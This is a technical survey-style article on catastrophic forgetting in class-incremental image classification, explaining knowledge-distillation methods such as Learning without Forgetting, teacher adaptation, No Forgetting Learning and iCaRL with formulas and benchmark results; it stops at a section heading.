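# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning and the knowledge-distillation methods meant to limit it, from Learning without Forgetting to Co2L and NCI

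## Class-incremental learning, forgetting and knowledge distillation

Class-incremental learning is the problem of training one classifier on classes that arrive in successive batches, so that by the end it can choose among all of them. Neural networks handle it badly. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it on two classes at a time (aeroplanes and cars, then birds and cats, and so on), with fifty passes through the images of each pair and no return to earlier pairs. When tested on pictures from all ten classes, the network had a mean accuracy of 19.62% over ten runs, compared with 92.20% when it was trained on all ten classes together.

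A network scores just under 20% when it labels the last two of ten classes almost perfectly but no longer predicts the other eight, because the last two make up a fifth of the test images.

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The obvious cure is to keep all the data and retrain from scratch whenever new classes arrive. Practitioners in industry tend to do this despite the computation required, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But keeping all the data is not always possible. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of robots with little storage and health records that the law forbids anyone to keep for long. Many methods therefore save a copy of the network before each new batch of classes arrives and penalize the network during training for departing from that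 copy. This is called knowledge distillation, and its variants differ mainly in what they try to preserve.

### Three settings

Most of the literature calls each batch of classes a task, though some papers use "experience" or "context" instead. There are three standard forms of learning a sequence of tasks, which differ in what the network has to work out at test time.

In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each test image belongs to. Given a picture from the second pair above, it only has to decide between bird and cat. In domain-incremental learning, the inputs change but the possible answers do not, as when a system learns to recognise objects indoors and later the same objects outdoors. The network is not told which domain an image comes from, and it does not need to know because the answers are the same in both. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new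 classes and the network is not told which task an image belongs to, so it must choose among all the classes seen so far.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, write the three settings as three different functions. Let X be the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of labels within a task. Task-incremental learning needs a function from X × C to Y, domain-incremental learning a function from X to Y, and class-incremental learning a function from X to C × Y. The task label moves from the input side to the output side, and something that came free becomes part of the problem.

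The effect on accuracy is large. The 2022 comparison used CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives mean accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. Joint training, the usual upper reference, trains on every class at once. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that seem to have mattered most for earlier tasks.

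| Accuracy on split CIFAR-100 (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC nearly matches joint training when the task label is available, but barely helps when it is not. In class-incremental learning, the network must distinguish classes it has never seen together. If it learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, it must also separate cats from cows. Preserving what it learned about cats and dogs is not enough, because that never included the boundary between cats and cows. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this limits every method that relies only on regularisation, meaning a penalty for change. Distillation is such a method, so the suspected limit would apply to much of the work discussed below.

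In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias ranked the settings by difficulty, with class-incremental learning the hardest. The ranking holds for accuracy but is less certain for the network's internal features. In *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann found that domain-incremental training damaged these features about as much as class-incremental training did.

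### Why networks forget

Researchers saw early on that training a network on a second task would disturb the first, since the same weights serve both. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors guessed that the damage might be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on old material could largely cancel out. But when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, even a little training on the second set erased much of what the networks had learned from the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less under similar conditions. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues stress that the network has enough capacity for both sets, since it learns both when they are interleaved.

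To see what goes wrong, it helps to take the network apart. The backbone is everything up to the last layer, and it turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), the feature vector. These vectors, considered apart from any classifier that uses them, are the network's representation. Some methods add a small extra network, the projection head, which maps features to vectors of length one called embeddings. The classifier is the last layer. It holds a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and computes a score, the logit:

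z_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),  loss = −log p_y

The first cause of forgetting is in the classifier. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. Suppose the network is now training on ships and trucks. No image has the label "cat", so the derivative for the cat logit is always positive and gradient descent keeps lowering that logit. The bias b_cat falls, and the weight vector w_cat turns away from the features of the current images. Masana and colleagues call the result task-recency bias. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, they found larger weight vectors and higher biases for the most recent classes,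 even though the network also trained on 2,000 stored images of old classes.

The simplest repair tested was to leave the old classes' weights alone and compute the loss over the current classes only. With plain sequential training on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 80.7% after the first task to 7.9% after the last. The repair raised the final figure to 10.1%. The downward push on the old classes therefore does contribute to forgetting, but stopping it recovers little accuracy, partly because logits that the network learned in separate sessions need not be on a common scale.

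A second cause is that the backbone's weights change to suit the new images, which also changes f(x) for old images. The classifier weights w_cat were fitted to the old features of cats, so they no longer fit once those features drift, even if w_cat itself hasn't changed. Nothing in the new loss rewards keeping a feature that the new task doesn't need. *Co2L* (Cha, Lee and Shin, 2021) gives the example of a network that can rely on colour alone to separate apples from bananas. If its next task is to separate apples from strawberries, colour no longer helps and may disappear from the features altogether.

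The remaining cause is the missing comparison between cats and cows, which Masana and colleagues call inter-task confusion. It would exist even if nothing drifted, and one of their baselines comes close to isolating it. They froze the backbone after the first task and kept the classifier weights of old classes fixed, so that nothing already learned could change. After ten tasks this network scored 14.4%, which is better than 7.9% but still too low for a useful classifier. Inter-task confusion may not be the only reason for the low score, since features learned from ten classes may also be poor for telling apart the other ninety. Freezing worked much better when the first task was larger or more varied.

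### Stored examples, stability and plasticity

The most direct way to let a model compare old classes with new ones is to keep a few old images in a replay buffer and mix them into later training. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to manage the buffer. It can hold a fixed number of images per class, in which case it grows with every task. Or it can hold a fixed total of M images, so that each of n classes gets M/n, rounded down, and some images of every old class are deleted when new classes arrive. With a total of 2,000 on CIFAR-100, each class has 200 images after the first task of ten classes and 20 after the last task.

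Accuracy depends on whether the memory holds a fixed total number of images or a fixed number per class. Using plain sequential training plus stored images on CIFAR-100, Masana and colleagues measured 61.7% after three tasks when 2,000 images were stored in total, and 46.0% when 20 were stored per class. By the tenth task the gap had narrowed to 37.9% versus 34.6%, because both policies then stored about the same number of images.

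Replay helps a great deal, but its accuracy remains far below that of joint training unless the buffer is large. In the CIFAR-10 experiment from the opening, Buzzega and colleagues raised accuracy from 19.62% to 44.79% with 200 stored images, to 57.74% with 500 and to 82.47% with 5,120, which is about a tenth of the training set. If the old classes share a 200-image buffer evenly, each has about 100 images when the second pair of classes arrives and about 25 when the last pair does, while each new class has 5,000. Because of this imbalance, the pressure on the old logits returns in a weaker form.

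Every such method faces a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Freezing all of a network's weights, for example, prevents forgetting but also prevents learning. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls the failure to learn new tasks intransigence, and reports that methods that forget less are usually more intransigent.

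### Distillation

Knowledge distillation began as a way to make models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) transferred what a large network, the teacher, had learned to a small one, the student. They trained the student on the correct labels and on the probabilities the teacher gave every class, because the probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times greater than the probability it gives "carrot".

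The trouble is that a good network gives the right class a probability close to one, and the informative remainder is too small to affect the loss. Their remedy is to divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Write v_k for the teacher's logits and z_k for the student's. Then

q_k = exp(v_k / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

distillation loss = −T² Σ_k q_k log p_k

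Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 2 they become 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%, so the cat's greater resemblance to a dog than to a truck has more influence on the loss. The factor T² compensates for gradients from the softened probabilities, which shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between this loss and any other. Many papers write the loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k), instead of a cross-entropy. The two differ by a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so they give the student the same gradients. At very high temperatures, and with each set of logits centred on zero, both amount to minimising the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's.

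"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports two experiments that bear on forgetting, although that was not its subject. Both used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the first, the student trained on data with every 3 removed and got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong. Most of the errors came from a bias for class 3 that was much too low, and raising it let the student classify 98.6% of the 3s correctly. In the second, the student trained only on 7s and 8s and made 47.3% errors on the full test set. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 reduced this to 13.2%. A teacher's outputs on some classes evidently contain a good deal of information about the others, and much of the student's error came from badly set biases. Handwritten digits are easy, however, and this teacher had trained on all ten digits together.

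In incremental learning the teacher is the network itself, as it stood when the previous task ended. Before the new task begins, one saves a frozen copy. The network then trains on

total loss = loss on the new classes + λ · distillation loss

where λ sets how strongly the copy holds the network back. A large λ buys stability at the price of plasticity. When the task is over, the updated network becomes the next teacher and the old copy can go. By the fifth task the teacher is therefore a copy that has itself been through three rounds of imperfect preservation.

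In the basic version, the teacher has no logits for the new classes, so the softmax in the distillation loss runs over the old classes only. Adding the same constant to every old logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. The distillation loss therefore preserves the score of cat relative to dog, but it does not penalize a uniform drop in the old logits, even if they all fall below those of ship and truck. The ordinary loss on the new images keeps pushing the old logits down. In this form, distillation limits drift but does little about recency bias. It also cannot supply the boundary between cat and cow, since the teacher never learned one.

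The loss also needs images on which to compare the two networks. Van de Ven and colleagues, who treat distillation as a way to regularise the function a network computes, call these inputs anchor points. The simplest choice is images from the new task, which tend to work when old and new inputs have a similar structure, as natural photographs do, but may not otherwise. Stored images from old tasks are more representative but require a buffer.

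### Measuring what survives

In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the classes it has seen so far. After each task, experimenters test it on every task up to that point. Let a(k, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task k. The table shows invented figures for three tasks of equal size.

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
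| After task 1 | 90 | – | – | 90 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 85 | – | 72.5 |
| After task 3 | 40 | 55 | 88 | 61 |

The last column is the average accuracy A_k, the mean of a(k, j) over the tasks seen so far. The final average accuracy is its last entry, 61%. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the whole column, (90 + 72.5 + 61) / 3 = 74.5%. It is usually higher because it includes the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse. Two papers may therefore report 74.5% and 61% for the same network. When tasks differ in size, researchers often weight the averages by the number of classes.

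Forgetting, as Chaudhry and colleagues define it, is the best accuracy a task ever had at an earlier stage minus its accuracy now:

F(k, j) = max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j)

In the table, task 1 has lost 90 − 40 = 50 points and task 2 has lost 85 − 55 = 30, so average forgetting is 40 points. Forgetting is measured from each task's maximum accuracy so that it takes into account any improvement after the first measurement. If accuracy on a task goes 70%, 80%, 60%, 50%, the loss is 30 points from the peak. Measuring from the first value would give 20 and miss the improvement to 80%.

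Masana and colleagues don't use this measure for class-incremental learning, with good reason. Choosing among thirty classes is harder than choosing among ten, so accuracy on task 1 would fall even in a network that had retained everything it learned. Some of the 50 points therefore come from the larger number of classes, not from forgetting. The measure also favors a method that never learned much, because its accuracy has little room to fall.

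Intransigence, the accuracy of a jointly trained network on the newest task minus a(k, k), has a similar weakness. If joint training gave 82% on task 3, the network in the table would have an intransigence of −6. A negative value is meant to show that earlier learning helped, but a classifier that assigns nearly every input to the newest classes can also produce one. For these reasons, average accuracy, reported alongside that of joint training, is the safest single measure.

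None of these figures distinguishes damage to the classifier from damage to the features. To assess the features separately, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the backbone, train a new linear classifier on its features with labelled images from the tasks in question, and take that classifier's accuracy as a measure of the representation. A probe can score well on old tasks where the network's own classifier fails.

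Three benchmarks recur in this literature, each made by splitting an existing image collection into tasks. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and those in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are 64 by 64. The table lists class-incremental accuracies after the last task.

| Benchmark | Usual split | Plain sequential (%) | Joint training (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 19.62 | 92.20 | Buzzega and colleagues |
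| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 tasks of 10 classes | 7.71 | 49.78 | van de Ven and colleagues, 2022 |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | 10 tasks of 20 classes | 7.92 | 59.99 | Buzzega and colleagues |

The way classes are split into tasks varies, and CIFAR-100 has the most variants. A common one starts with fifty classes and adds the rest in ten tasks of five, which gives the backbone much better initial training.

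The joint-training figures also vary. The 49.78% for CIFAR-100 comes from a small network whose convolutional layers were pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* (Lanza, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on all hundred classes for 1,000 epochs and reached linear-probe accuracies of 70.24% and 73.97% with two different loss functions. A class-incremental method that scores 45% is about 5 points below joint training in the first set-up and 25 to 29 points below it in the second.

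## Learning without Forgetting and the distillation of old outputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) was the first method to use distillation to limit forgetting. Li and Hoiem (2016) intended it for cases such as a household robot that can already recognise a default set of objects and has to learn the objects in a particular house without the original training images.

They split the network's weights into three groups. The shared weights θ_s make up nearly the whole network, θ_o is the last layer for the old classes, and θ_n is a new last layer for the new ones. Training has four steps:

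1. Run each image of the new task through the old network and record the probabilities y_o that it gives the old classes.
2. Add an output unit with random weights for each new class.
3. Freeze θ_s and θ_o, and train θ_n alone until it converges.
4. Unfreeze everything and train all the weights together, still on new images only.

Each new image therefore has two targets, its own label and the recorded y_o. The image shows none of the old classes, so y_o does not classify it correctly. For example, a photograph of a ship might get 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A network that still produces these values for the ship has kept some of the computation it used on cats and dogs.

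The loss is

loss = λ_o · L_old + L_new + R

L_new = −log ŷ_n(correct class), with a softmax over the new classes only

L_old = −Σ_i y′_i log ŷ′_i, summed over the old classes

y′_i = y_i^(1/T) / Σ_j y_j^(1/T), and likewise for ŷ′_i

ŷ denotes the current network's probabilities, and R is weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Raising probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one is the same as dividing the logits by T, so L_old is Hinton's distillation loss without the factor T², a constant that can be included in λ_o. Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 by searching on held-out data. With several old tasks, each has its own softmax and L_old, and the losses are summed.

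Suppose the old classes are cat and dog, and the old network gave some new image the logits (2, 1). After a while the training has moved them to (0, 1). At T = 2 the recorded probabilities are about (0.62, 0.38) and the current ones (0.38, 0.62). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

0.62 · ln(0.62 / 0.38) + 0.38 · ln(0.38 / 0.62) ≈ 0.12

The gradient on each logit is (p_k − q_k) / T, where p_k is the current probability of class k and q_k is the recorded one. This is about −0.12 for cat and +0.12 for dog. (The magnitude matches the divergence only by coincidence.) Gradient descent raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit by equal amounts. If nothing else acts on them, they settle at (1, 0), where the loss is back at its minimum, rather than returning to (2, 1).

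### Results with separate outputs

Li and Hoiem began with AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, trained on either ImageNet (1,000 object classes) or Places365 (365 scene classes). They then added a new task with a smaller dataset, such as CUB, which has about 6,000 training photographs of 200 bird species. Fine-tuning trains the shared weights on the new task without protecting the old one. Feature extraction freezes the shared weights and trains a small classifier on top, so accuracy on the old task is the same as the original network's. The table gives means over three runs.

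| Accuracy on old / new task (%) | ImageNet, then CUB | Places365, then CUB | ImageNet, then MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | 57.0 / 52.5 | 51.7 / 22.5 | 57.1 / 98.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.9 / 57.0 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.0 / 99.3 |
| LwF | 54.7 / 57.7 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 49.8 / 99.3 |
| Joint training | 55.3 / 56.6 | 50.2 / 36.3 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

When a bird classification task followed ImageNet, LwF lost 2.3 points on ImageNet, while fine-tuning lost 6.1. LwF also did slightly better than fine-tuning on the bird task, which Li and Hoiem had not expected. They attributed this to the old outputs acting as a regulariser. LwF beat fine-tuning on the new task in four of their seven dataset pairings.

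LwF did less well with VGG, a larger 16-layer network. Adding the bird task lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8.2 points with LwF, 18.1 with fine-tuning and only 0.2 with joint training.

Learning without Forgetting reports two side experiments that bear on why the method works. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the outputs gave a worse trade-off between old and new accuracy. The exact way of comparing old and new outputs hardly mattered, since plain squared or absolute differences performed almost as well as the distillation loss.

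All of this is task-incremental learning, so a bird competes only with other birds.

### The level of the old scores

In class-incremental use the bird also competes with the old classes, so it matters how high the old logits are as a group. L_old does not control that, because a constant c added to every old logit cancels out of the softmax:

exp((z_k + c) / T) / Σ_j exp((z_j + c) / T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

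Adding the same constant to all of an image's old logits leaves the distillation loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from image to image. The loss's gradients with respect to these logits, (p_k − q_k) / T, sum to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the loss never pushes the average old logit up or down.

The loss on the new labels pushes down the average of the old logits. Take a ship photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, in one softmax. The cross-entropy gradients are about +0.67, +0.24 and −0.91, so gradient descent raises ship and lowers cat and dog, cat faster than dog. Distillation resists the change in the gap between cat and dog, but nothing resists the fall in their average. If both logits drop by three and the drop carries over to a photograph of a cat, its cat and dog logits go from (2, 1) to (−1, −2). The ship logit of 0 is then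 the highest, yet L_old is still at its minimum because the gap between cat and dog hasn't changed.

*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of the distillation term by training on CIFAR-100 with and without it. Both runs had five tasks of twenty classes each and used a few stored images of old classes. The models were then tested on 8,000 images of old classes and 2,000 of new ones.

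| Errors after the fifth task | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Old image taken for another old class | 1,333 | 1,012 |
| Old image taken for a new class | 4,027 | 4,314 |
| New image misclassified | 314 | 383 |

Among the old images that the network assigned to an old class, distillation raised the share classified correctly from 66% to 73%. But it also led the network to assign more old images to new classes, and overall accuracy fell from 43.3% to 42.9%. Distillation had helped the network tell the old classes apart, as intended, but the added confusion with new classes cancelled the gain. Zhao and colleagues then corrected the classifier's weights directly.

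One might put the new classes into the softmax too. Zhou and colleagues write the class-incremental version of LwF in one line, as the loss on the new label plus

−Σ_k S_k(old network) log S_k(current network)

summed over the old classes, where S is the softmax. Everything depends on which logits share that last softmax. If it covers only the old classes, the constant is free. If it covers all classes, sinking old logits do raise the loss, but the term then works against the label. On a ship photograph it rewards probability on cat and dog. At T = 1 and with weight λ on the term, the total loss is lowest when "ship" gets a probability of 1 / (1 + λ), which is only one half at λ = 1.

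### New images that do not resemble the old classes

The other weakness is that the student's agreement with the old network guarantees little when the training images look nothing like the old classes. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) gives the example of an animal classifier whose old classes are a whale and several land animals, and whose new classes are all land animals. The old network gives "whale" a probability near zero on every new image. The student learns to reproduce those probabilities, which biases it against whales in general.

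Besides the bias, distillation leaves a gap in what it preserves. When the recorded and current probabilities for "whale" are both close to zero, the gradient on the whale logit is also close to zero. The features that distinguish a whale from, say, a shark can then change freely, as long as the outputs on land animals stay the same.

Li and Hoiem's figures show how much this can matter. They included MNIST expecting LwF to do badly, since handwritten digits are unrelated to ImageNet. LwF lost 7.3 points of ImageNet accuracy, not much better than fine-tuning's 10.1. Joint training lost almost nothing, so one network could do both tasks, but digit images were poor data for finding it with LwF.

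### Adapting the teacher

Part of the disagreement between teacher and student has little to do with forgetting. *Adapt Your Teacher* (Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues, 2023) traced it to batch normalisation, a standard layer in convolutional networks that subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by its standard deviation. The layer keeps running averages of these statistics from the images it trains on. A frozen teacher normalises new images with the averages of the old task, while the student uses statistics from the new images, so the two would give different outputs even with identical weights. Training then changes the student's weights to cancel that difference, which overwrites old knowledge.

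Their remedy, teacher adaptation, keeps the teacher's weights frozen but updates its statistics on the new images during training. They tested it without stored images on three forms of output distillation. The first uses a single softmax over all old classes, the second uses a separate softmax for each earlier task, as LwF does, and the third uses a sigmoid to compare each class's logit separately. The figures are average incremental accuracies on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, before and after adaptation.

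| Average incremental accuracy (%) | 10 equal tasks | 20 equal tasks | 50 classes first, then 25 tasks of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 42.5 → 45.3 | 31.9 → 37.1 | 17.6 → 26.2 |
| One softmax per task | 43.7 → 46.2 | 34.6 → 36.3 | 14.6 → 22.0 |
| One sigmoid per class | 39.4 → 44.9 | 32.9 → 36.8 | 19.1 → 26.1 |

The three forms differ in how freely the old logits can shift. A single softmax lets all the old logits for an image shift by one shared constant, a softmax per task allows a separate constant for each earlier task, and the sigmoid form allows no shift. The sigmoid form still does not clearly outperform the other two, so the free constant is not the whole problem. A likely reason is that the sigmoid form fixes the old logits only on images of new classes, the same problem as in the whale example. Szatkowski and colleagues add that a sigmoid barely responds to changes in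 a logit already far from zero.

After ten equal tasks, accuracy was 27.5% with a single softmax and 32.2% with adaptation. Plain sequential training reached 7.9% in experiments by Masana and colleagues. Szatkowski and colleagues used the same software but their own training settings. Output distillation thus helps considerably even without old images, though it still falls well short of joint training.

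The ablations make the explanation fairly convincing. Training the teacher's weights a little on the new data raised final accuracy to 31.2–31.5%, but the gain almost disappeared when the teacher's statistics were frozen (27.3–28.2%). Replacing batch normalisation with layers that do not depend on the rest of the batch lowered accuracy to around 22%. The advantage of adaptation also grew with the amount of noise added to the images of every other task.

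Adapting the teacher doesn't always help. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, with fifty learned first and the rest in ten tasks, adaptation lowered accuracy from 57.9% to 57.2% with a single softmax and from 56.2% to 52.1% with sigmoids. After fifty varied classes, the teacher's batch-normalisation averages already suit the remaining data. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that enough stored images would also make adaptation unnecessary. Networks without batch normalisation, including most vision transformers, have nothing to adapt.

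### Masking the teacher's outputs

LwF's teacher has no outputs for the new classes. Some implementations, however, build a network with outputs for every class from the start, and then the teacher does give new classes a probability, from units that never saw an example. Zhu (2026), in *HSI Image Enhancement Classification Based on Knowledge Distillation*, argues that distilling these outputs misleads the student. Let O be the old classes and N the new ones, let q_N and p_N be the total probabilities that teacher and student give to N, and let q̂_j = q_j / q_N and p̂_j = p_j / p_N. The divergence over all classes then splits into three terms:

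Σ_{k in O} q_k log(q_k / p_k) + q_N log(q_N / p_N) + q_N Σ_{j in N} q̂_j log(q̂_j / p̂_j)

The last term makes the student copy how the teacher divides probability among classes the teacher was never trained on. The middle term ties the student's total probability for those classes to the teacher's untrained outputs. Zhu masks these outputs out of the loss. The idea of splitting the loss comes from decoupled knowledge distillation, a network-compression technique that separates the correct class from the rest and weights the two parts independently.

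If the mask leaves only old logits in the softmax, the loss reduces to LwF's distillation term, which does not change when the same constant is added to every old logit. This form of masking fixes a problem that the original LwF did not have.

Zhu adds a relabelling step. If the teacher gives a new image a score above some threshold for an old class, the image takes that class's label during training and stands in for the missing old data.

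The tests used hyperspectral images, which record up to hundreds of wavelengths per pixel, and added new classes only once after the initial training. On the Salinas dataset, overall accuracy was 59.7% without relabelling or masking, 66.2% with relabelling alone, 94.8% with masking alone and 98.7% with both.

The comparison with other methods is less trustworthy. Zhu reports 98.5% on the Botswana dataset, against 21.5% for LwF and 78.5% for the best competing method, DCPRN, but took the other methods' figures from the earlier DCPRN paper. All fourteen class accuracies given for DCPRN on Botswana are repeated, with the same standard deviations, for different classes in the Houston dataset. At least one of the two columns must be a copying error.

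### No Forgetting Learning

Vahedifar and Zhang (2025), in *No Forgetting Learning*, keep the distillation of old outputs and change the order of training. The network has three parts (backbone, old outputs and new outputs), and at any stage one can train or freeze each of them, which gives eight combinations. They reject five. Training the backbone and new outputs with the old outputs frozen, for instance, changes the features on which the old outputs depend. The other three combinations form a sequence:

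1. Train only the new outputs.
2. Freeze the new outputs, and train the backbone and old outputs on the new labels plus a distillation term against the recorded old logits H.
3. Train everything, with distillation against two sets of targets. One is H. The other, H′, comes from the backbone as it stands after the second stage, joined to the original old outputs.

The last stage has the loss

α · KD(H, O) + (1 − α) · KD(H′, O) + cross-entropy on the new labels

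where O stands for the current old-class logits, KD is the softened cross-entropy used in LwF, and α sets the balance between the two targets. The first stage is LwF's warm-up and the last is close to its joint training, so the novelty lies in the middle stage and in H′. An extended version, NFL+, also trains a small auto-encoder, a network that compresses features and reconstructs them, on the features of each task before its images go. It then penalises changes in the compressed features and rescales the recorded logits to counter the bias towards new classes.

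| Accuracy after ten tasks (%) | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental | ImageNet, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 52.86 | 19.56 | 11.24 |
| No Forgetting Learning | 58.42 | 41.20 | 27.15 |
| NFL+ | 70.68 | 53.70 | 38.42 |

LwF lost 33 points on CIFAR-100 when it had to choose among all classes, while the base version of No Forgetting Learning lost only 17. The order of the stages seems to matter, since accuracy fell to about the level of LwF when Vahedifar and Zhang merged them into a single phase with all the loss terms at once. Training in stages takes two and a half to three times as long as one fine-tuning pass.

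The size of the lead is open to doubt, though, because the baselines look weak. LwF scored 19.56%, well below the 27.5% that Szatkowski and colleagues got on the same benchmark with a single-softmax version and a smaller network. The replay method DER++ scored 21.20% with 2,000 stored images, while Masana and colleagues got 37.9% from plain replay with the same number. The reported accuracy and forgetting also imply that LwF averaged only about 67% on each task right after learning it, against 89% for NFL+, so much of the gap between them arose before any forgetting. Vahedifar and Zhang tuned every method's settings on the first task alone, which is realistic but may suit some methods better than others.

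The scheme also does not fix the level of the old scores. The distillation terms use a softmax over the old logits and the cross-entropy covers the new ones, so no part of the loss puts the two groups on a common scale. Rescaling the recorded logits in NFL+ changes the targets inside the old softmax, but adding a constant to all the old logits still leaves the loss unchanged. The gains more likely come from a backbone that drifts less. Vahedifar and Zhang acknowledge that the recorded outputs become unreliable when successive tasks differ widely, and that they cannot recalibrate these outputs without stored examples.

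## iCaRL, Dark Experience Replay and distillation with stored examples

Stored images of old classes let a model keep training on those classes and compare them with new ones, which distillation on new images alone does not allow. *iCaRL* ("incremental classifier and representation learning"; Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) combines stored images with distillation and does not use the trained classifier at test time.

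### How iCaRL works

iCaRL stores a fixed total of images, divided equally among the classes seen so far, and picks them by a procedure called herding. Let μ be the mean feature vector of all training images of a class, computed while the class is new. The first pick is the image whose features lie closest to μ. Each later pick is the image that brings the average of the picks so far closest to μ:

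p_k = argmin over x of ‖ μ − (1/k) · [f(x) + Σ_{j<k} f(p_j)] ‖

This produces a ranked list of images for each class. When new classes arrive and every old class has to give up space, iCaRL deletes images from the end of each list, and the features of the remaining images still average to approximately μ. iCaRL has to rank the images before discarding most of them because it cannot recompute μ afterwards.

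Before training on new classes, iCaRL runs every new and stored image through the current network and records the old-class outputs q_y. Each class has its own sigmoid output, g_y(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_y · f(x))), with no softmax across classes. The network then trains on all these images with

loss = −Σ_{new y} [t_y log g_y + (1 − t_y) log(1 − g_y)] − Σ_{old y} [q_y log g_y + (1 − q_y) log(1 − g_y)]

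summed over images, where t_y is 1 for the image's own class and 0 for the others. For a stored photograph of a cat, the label only tells the network that the picture shows neither a ship nor a truck. The target for "cat" is whatever the old network gave, so the student inherits any mistake the old network made on that photograph.

To classify an image, iCaRL ignores the weights w_y. It averages the features of each class's stored images, scales the average μ_y to length one, and picks the class with the nearest average:

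label = argmin over y of ‖ f(x) − μ_y ‖

Because f(x) also has length one here, this is the same as picking the class with the largest μ_y · f(x). The rule is still a linear classifier, but with μ_y in place of w_y.

That substitution removes two sources of bias towards new classes. When the backbone changes, w_cat no longer matches its features, but iCaRL recomputes μ_cat with the current backbone after every task. Training on ships and trucks also distorts w_cat directly, but not μ_cat, which always has the same length as the other averages. The backbone itself remains biased because it still trains on far more images of ships than of cats.

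Rebuffi and colleagues found that after ten tasks on CIFAR-100, iCaRL spread its predictions almost evenly over the hundred classes, while a network trained with distillation but no stored images favoured recent ones. The stored images also represented their classes well. Computing class means from all the training data, as the ordinary nearest-class-mean rule does, raised average incremental accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

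### What each part contributes

The same experiments disabled iCaRL's parts one at a time, using a ResNet-32 and 2,000 stored images. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Average incremental accuracy (%) | 50 tasks of 2 | 10 tasks of 10 | 2 tasks of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, no stored images | 11.7 | 44.4 | 64.5 |
| Stored images only | 57.0 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Stored images and distillation | 36.6 | 59.3 | 68.2 |
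| Stored images and nearest mean | 57.6 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| All three (iCaRL) | 57.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 |

With ten tasks, most of the gain comes from the stored images. Adding them to distillation raises accuracy by 14.9 points, while adding distillation to stored images raises it by 1.2 points with the trained classifier and 4.2 with the nearest-mean classifier. With two tasks, distillation adds 6.7 points with the trained classifier and 3.3 with the nearest-mean classifier.

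With fifty tasks, distillation lowers the trained classifier's accuracy by 20 points, probably because each teacher in the chain passes on the errors of the one before. The nearest-mean rule recovers all of that loss, which suggests that the damage was mostly in the classifier weights and not in the features.

### Correcting the classifier

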